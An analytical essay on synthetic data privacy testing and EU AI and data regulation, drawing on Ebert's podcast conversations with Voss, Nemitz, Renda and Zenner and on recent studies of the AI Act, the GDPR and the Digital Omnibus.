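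The white paper is more convincing, and Ebert's own example of the card payments helps to explain why. Thousands of people may shop at each of the three merchants, so none of the payments looks unusual, but only one customer may have made all three on those dates. Removing billionaires and people with rare diseases does not protect that customer. The generator also has to avoid memorising the combination, and the company has to test whether it has been memorised.

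### How to measure a leak

Early tests measured the distance between each synthetic record and the most similar real one. That is simple to calculate, but it is hard to say what a given distance means for anybody's privacy. Newer tests simulate an attacker who has the synthetic table and wants to learn about the real people behind it. Boudewijn and colleagues describe four kinds of attack:

- **Singling out:** the attacker finds a combination of traits that only one person in the real data has.
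- **Linkability:** the attacker connects records about the same person in different data sets.
- **Attribute inference:** the attacker knows some facts about a person and works out another, such as a diagnosis.
- **Membership inference:** the attacker learns that a person's record was in the training data. If those were the records of cancer patients, this alone reveals that the person probably has cancer.

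One way to test for membership inference is to take records of similar people and make many small data sets, half of which include the target's record. The tester trains a generator on each data set, then trains a classifier to tell from a generator's output whether the target was included. The tester then applies the classifier to the synthetic table being tested. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a much higher success rate across many targets suggests that the synthetic data leaks who was in the original data.

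Attribute inference needs a different baseline. When an attacker can guess a person's diagnosis with 60% confidence, the leak is serious if their confidence would otherwise have been 10%, and much smaller if it would have been 50%.

An average can also hide a high risk to a small group. Suppose a membership attack is right 50% of the time for 9,900 customers and 95% of the time for 100 customers from a small minority. The overall rate is 50.45%, close to guessing, even though the attacker is right about nearly everyone in the minority. Boudewijn and colleagues warn that synthetic data often doesn't protect all groups equally. This matters for Ebert's argument because a company that makes synthetic data to help minorities may be exposing them more than other customers. The company would have to test each group separately to find out.

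The results depend on what the tester assumes about the attacker. An attacker who can run the generator as often as they like can do more than one who has only a published table. A test also can't rule out a better attack that nobody has tried. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the generator. But there is no agreed setting that makes data anonymous, and more noise can make the data less useful. Boudewijn and colleagues would still test the output even when differential privacy is used.

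The white paper presents Anonymeter as the tool that comes closest to connecting the technical tests with the law, because it measures singling out, linkability and inference, the three risks that EU regulators use to assess anonymisation. Matteo Giomi, who led the research behind Anonymeter, co-wrote the white paper, but France's data protection authority has also given the tool a favourable opinion.

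### The standard Ebert wants

Ebert proposes a common standard to address this uncertainty. She told Raji in 2021 that synthetic data differs from vendor to vendor and that the industry needed a shared way to assess its privacy. That December, she told Voss that the IEEE group, which had just started, would work with regulators to establish when synthetic data can "be considered as fully anonymous and then safely shared".

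Serena Elizabeth Marshall, the other DNV researcher, told SYNTHIA that this uncertainty makes institutions hesitant to share synthetic data. She too wants clearer thresholds from regulators.

Progress has been slow. The IEEE group's page says it also plans workshops, a report on fair synthetic data and a report on using synthetic data to audit AI. When the white paper came out in October 2025, a paper covering bias audits was still only a possible next step. The white paper also recommends a privacy standard, but in August 2026 the association's page for the group listed no active standards project.

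The IEEE approved a different project in June 2026, under another chair. The *Standard for Synthetic Data Fidelity and Utility Verification* will cover how to check that synthetic data used for testing and validation is realistic and useful. Its stated scope doesn't include privacy, so a bank won't be able to use it to check whether a synthetic table is anonymous.

A privacy standard might not do so either. Boudewijn and colleagues consider it impossible to set one risk threshold for every use, because a single threshold would be too loose for some data and needlessly strict for others. A hospital that lets a few approved researchers use a table on its own computers can accept more risk than one that publishes the table online. A standard could still specify which attacks to simulate, what to assume about the attacker and how to report results for small groups. Customers could then compare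 vendors' privacy claims, including MOSTLY AI's, but data protection authorities and courts would still have to decide how much risk the GDPR allows.

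## Whether European regulation builds trust or slows innovation

Ebert wants Europe to regulate AI, but she also thinks European law makes AI harder to build. These views are largely compatible because she mostly praises the AI Act and complains about the GDPR. She discussed both laws in 2022 with Voss, Nemitz and Renda, who disagree more with one another than with her.

### What Ebert wants from the law

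In the Nemitz episode from MOSTLY AI, Ebert called the AI Act a "really positive undertaking". She rejected the argument that legislators should wait until they know more about AI, because she wants guard rails in place while society can still shape how people use it. She told Renda, in his episode from MOSTLY AI, that she liked the draft's iterative approach, in which the EU would set a starting point and revise it as experts learned more. If that works, uncertainty about AI's future is a reason to write a law that can change rather than to have none.

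Nemitz especially wanted a simple law that people must always know when they are dealing with a machine. Ebert replied that this was important but "not sufficient", since such notices will be everywhere once AI is. She said people also need a way to give feedback and to get decisions about them changed.

Ebert was right about that, because a woman who learns that an algorithm rejected her loan application can't do much with the information. The adopted Act partly addresses this. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a company relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects them. The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision, but only when a machine makes it alone. So the GDPR, the law Ebert is less happy with, already included part of what she asked for.

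She criticizes that law most clearly in the Voss episode from MOSTLY AI. She said she appreciated living in a place with such high privacy standards, but would prefer "a different balance" between protecting privacy and making detailed, accurate data available for AI. She also relayed industry feedback that the law's complexity was "really frightening many practitioners because they lack the lawyers". She thought this contradicted Europe's aim of moving faster.

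Her two wishes can conflict. Frequent revisions keep the law closer to the technology, but a firm without lawyers has to work through each one. When the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules at the last minute, a start-up that had already paid for advice on the old deadline gained little from the delay.

### Voss and Nemitz on the GDPR

Voss told Ebert that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and risked becoming a "data colony" of other regions. He blamed several things, including low investment and 27 separate national markets, but he spent longest on the GDPR, which he had worked on himself. His objections were of quite different kinds:

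- Authorities apply the law differently, even within Germany, which has 16 states.
- Official guidance arrives slowly and isn't practical enough.
- Parts of the text are unclear.
- Some technologies don't fit it. Nobody can delete personal data from a blockchain, for instance, and in cloud computing it is hard to say who is responsible for the processing.
- Its basic principles may be out of date. These include collecting as little data as possible and using it only for the purpose for which it was collected.

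The EU could fix the first two without changing the law or weakening anyone's protections. Fixing the last would change the GDPR's purpose. Ebert's point about frightened practitioners supports the smaller fixes, while her wish for a different balance sounds closer to the larger one. She told Voss "I completely agree" several times, but didn't ask which he would do first or what people would lose if companies could re-use their data for new purposes.

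But Ebert's own proposal, synthetic data, was more modest than Voss's because it would leave the GDPR's principles unchanged. Voss also wanted to reopen parts of the law, and complained that Parliament had no majority for doing so because his colleagues regarded the GDPR as a gold standard.

Nemitz, who led the Commission's work on the GDPR, thought calls to rewrite it were neither helpful nor wise. He said the GDPR implements a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so businesses have to adapt to the law, not the other way round. He thought the time for voluntary AI ethics was over and that binding rules are also fairer to companies, because every competitor has to follow them.

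Nemitz and Voss also disagree about how often laws should change. Voss wants legislation to be a "living document" that Parliament can fix quickly. Nemitz dismissed the idea that law must keep up with code as a typical lobbyist's line. He thinks the best laws, such as constitutions, use open language that later generations can reinterpret without amending it. Ebert sided with Voss in his episode, saying that regulations should be open to change. When she spoke to Renda, she cited Nemitz's view that democracies need time to reach agreement, and said Europe would have to find a balance.

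Ebert asked Nemitz what he would say to people who fear that the GDPR will stop Europe from leading in responsible AI. He said he knew of no concrete AI projects failing because of it, and offered to help anyone who had one find a lawful solution. He added that many uses of AI need no personal data and that medical research has broad exemptions. He also recalled lobbyists predicting that the GDPR would cost Europe something like 6% of its GDP, which he had never believed.

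Ebert pressed the point, saying industry worried that the law would slow AI development, not block it completely, and that European firms could fall behind faster ones in China or the United States. Nemitz answered that only dictatorships would buy AI built with a dictatorship's values, while AI built under European law could sell anywhere. That may be a good reason not to copy China, but it doesn't apply to a European firm that loses six months to an American one.

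Ebert could have brought up the cancer records she had described to Voss, which researchers couldn't get for privacy reasons. That case seems to be what Nemitz was asking for, in a field where he said the GDPR was no obstacle. He might have replied that the GDPR allowed the research and whoever held the records was being too cautious, or that a national health law was to blame. Either answer would have shown whether the text of the GDPR needs to change or only the way people apply it.

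She also put the criticism differently to the two men. She told Voss in her own voice that the balance should change, but with Nemitz she attributed the worry to "many" people and to industry. A host may vary the framing to get a better answer, but the difference makes the Voss episode better evidence of what she thinks.

### Renda's unfinished half of the AI Act

Renda had worked on the study behind the Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act. He welcomed the Act's broad scope and outright bans but said it "stops halfway" because the draft sorted AI systems by risk without setting out how to update or enforce the categories. The draft left that work to a board with one representative for each member state, which he compared to a meeting of national governments. He wanted an independent expert group, regular cooperation with the regulators of particular industries, and a forum open to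 businesses, academics and civil society.

He also doubted that regulators could keep up using traditional methods. Google had told him in about 2019 that it made some 160 major updates to its search algorithm a year, so a version might be replaced before an inspector had finished checking it. He proposed connecting regulators to companies' systems for continuous monitoring. Ebert agreed, and suggested also giving users an easy way to report behaviour that looks wrong.

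Ebert told Renda that she had heard a suggestion to put the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, in charge of enforcing the Act. She thought AI affected too many parts of life for that and wanted regulators with expertise beyond privacy. Renda agreed, although he acknowledged the privacy authorities' knowledge of data. He pointed out that the GDPR tries to limit flows of personal data while newer EU laws encourage some kinds of sharing, so a privacy regulator would tend to consider only the first aim.

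This advice suits Ebert's employer, but it is still good. Whether a credit model is accurate or discriminates is not mainly a question of privacy.

The adopted Act is closer to what she and Renda wanted. It kept the board and added a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum that includes industry and civil society. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and financial supervisors will normally check the AI that banks use for lending.

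Jahangir's *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty and More* lists reported reasons why the Commission was considering a delay to the Act, including pressure from industry and the US government. Another was difficulty in finishing the technical standards, which turn the Act's duties into requirements an engineer can check. Renda warned that a company can't prepare well for a duty when nobody has settled what counts as meeting it. This uncertainty explains practitioners' nervousness better than the strictness of the rules does.

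Ebert asked Renda why the draft did so little about social media platforms, which may do small harm to each user but great harm to democracy. He said the Commission had deliberately left platforms to other laws to avoid overlap. He also admitted that the Act was designed for cases where a single system harms a single person, and that it handles slow, collective damage badly.

Renda criticizes the GDPR for very different reasons than Voss does. He thinks authorities enforce it too weakly, especially in countries such as Ireland, where many technology giants are based and the regulator has too few resources. He also said that big platforms use the law "as a sword" by citing privacy when they refuse to share data with smaller rivals. Meanwhile, a conglomerate can combine what it learns from several of its own services. If he is right, relaxing the law for everyone could help the giants most,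 because they already have the most data.

Nemitz, the GDPR's strongest defender among Ebert's guests, also thinks complexity helps rich companies, because they can afford to manage it. His view supports Ebert's worry about firms without lawyers, although he blames lobbyists for much of the complexity.

### Zenner and the turn to strategy

By the March 2026 episode with Zenner, the conversation had moved past whether to regulate. According to the notes to Ebert's *AI & Data Democratization Podcast*, the two outlined what Brussels still gets wrong on AI and debated what Europe urgently needed that year, starting with a long-term strategy for AI and data. The chapter headings suggest doubts about the money and attention Europe spends on chasing the most advanced models, and a preference for getting ordinary companies to use AI. One heading is about whether the business data that European companies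 already own could be Europe's real advantage.

That last idea fits Ebert's work well, but a heading doesn't show who argued for what, and there seems to be no published transcript. Ebert also doesn't appear to have published a view on the Digital Omnibus, which EU legislators were considering at the time, although she may have commented on social media.

### What delays and compliance cost

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly answers Nemitz's challenge. It used public sources to trace 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported that 11% of them (about 41) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK. The GDPR was the main regulatory cause. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but warned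 that enforcing the Act could cause delays later.

This supports Ebert's version of the complaint better than Voss's. European law has delayed some products, as she told Nemitz it might, but about nine in ten releases arrived without a recorded delay. So far, the evidence also supports her habit of praising one law and criticising the other. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only about ten months when the study period ended, and those for high-risk systems hadn't started.

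The comparison with Britain does not show why the delays differed. Britain has no AI Act, but it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so both places had similar privacy law and different delays. The four-percentage-point gap could reflect stricter authorities, other EU laws or the companies' own plans. Companies that dislike a rule also have a motive to blame it for a late launch, which matters because the study relies on public sources.

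In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) presented the result as evidence that data protection rules are stalling AI adoption. The study measured when models became available, not how many businesses used them. It also covered four large American companies with many lawyers, so it offers little evidence about the small European firms that Ebert was worried about. A delay can also have benefits. If a company spends three months giving people a way to keep their messages out of its training data, users get the model later but keep some control over their data.

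The evidence on smaller firms comes from interviews. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an October 2025 white paper, drew on interviews with people from organisations that the AI Act affects, plus one set of written answers. Interviewees struggled with overlapping laws, and small and medium-sized firms often found it hard to tell which rules applied to a particular use. For example, a start-up whose software analyses X-rays may have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's medical device law and the GDPR. Ebert had heard very similar accounts from practitioners. Interviews can show where firms have difficulty, but not how many do or what it costs them.

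Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that supporters of the EU's omnibus package, which covers cookies and data sharing as well as AI, say it will save €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is a total of about €11 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The saving would be welcome, but it is far too small to explain why Europe trails the United States in AI. If regulation explains much of that gap, the damage must come from products that were never built, which an estimate of administrative costs doesn't include.

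A better estimate may come from the Commission's "Digital Fitness Check", a review of how all the EU's digital laws together affect competitiveness. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the check is due to finish in early 2027, and the AI Act itself is scheduled for review in 2029.

### Whether regulation makes AI easier to sell

The benefits are even harder to measure. Nemitz thinks a European company can tell foreign customers that it is legally required to respect their rights and faces penalties if it doesn't. Ebert agreed that AI built under both the GDPR and the AI Act would reassure people about discrimination as well as privacy. Berjon similarly assumes in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) that businesses and citizens invest and trade in markets where they can rely on the rules and their enforcement.

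This is plausible, because people pay for safety they can't check, as with medicines. But Nemitz's examples of companies that advertise privacy were Apple and Microsoft, and he regretted that they weren't European. EU rules also bind American companies that sell in Europe, so compliance doesn't distinguish European firms from American ones there. The advantage would have to come from customers outside the EU.

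Renda gave Ebert a reason to doubt that advantage too. He said other countries copied the GDPR largely because the EU was first and nobody else had a model to offer. Once other powers write their own rules, the EU has to negotiate with them, which he thought it was poorly prepared to do. A buyer in Brazil may then care more about Brazilian law than about a European guarantee.

It is too early for a fair test of whether the AI Act builds trust. The duties most likely to earn it, such as checking a hiring tool for bias, haven't started to apply, so the public has little to judge the Act by. Companies already bear the cost of preparing for those duties.

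### The attempt to change the GDPR for AI

The Commission has taken up part of Voss's programme. Its omnibus package of November 2025 also proposed changes to the GDPR, which have moved more slowly than the AI Act amendment. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on a "legitimate interest" to train, test and validate AI on personal data. The proposal would also loosen the limits on sensitive data in AI development and narrow the definition of personal data, so that records could fall outside the GDPR for a company that can't identify anyone from them.

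In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities opposed changing the definition and saw no need for the addition on legitimate interest, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They have a point about the addition, because the GDPR already allows companies to rely on a legitimate interest and Article 88c would mainly confirm that this includes AI. But that confirmation would have some value to the practitioners Ebert described, who can't afford a lawyer's opinion on whether an old rule covers a new use.

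The definition matters more because it determines whether people have any rights under the GDPR. The member states sided with the authorities on this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition while making it easier to train AI.

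Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy" (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), Rudl (2026) interpreted the same position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy.

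None of this is law yet, because the Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In mid-November 2026, Turki still described the changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus*. She reported that the Commission had proposed them without a full impact assessment and that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, they would weaken employees' data rights.

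Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights at work. This is very similar to the power to question automated decisions, which Ebert told Nemitz people need. A reform that weakened such rights to give AI developers more data would provide the data access she wants but undermine that power.

It wouldn't clearly benefit her company, MOSTLY AI, either. A narrower definition of personal data would help the company, because more synthetic tables would count as anonymous. But Article 88c could hurt it, because a bank that may train its models on real customer records has less reason to buy synthetic data.
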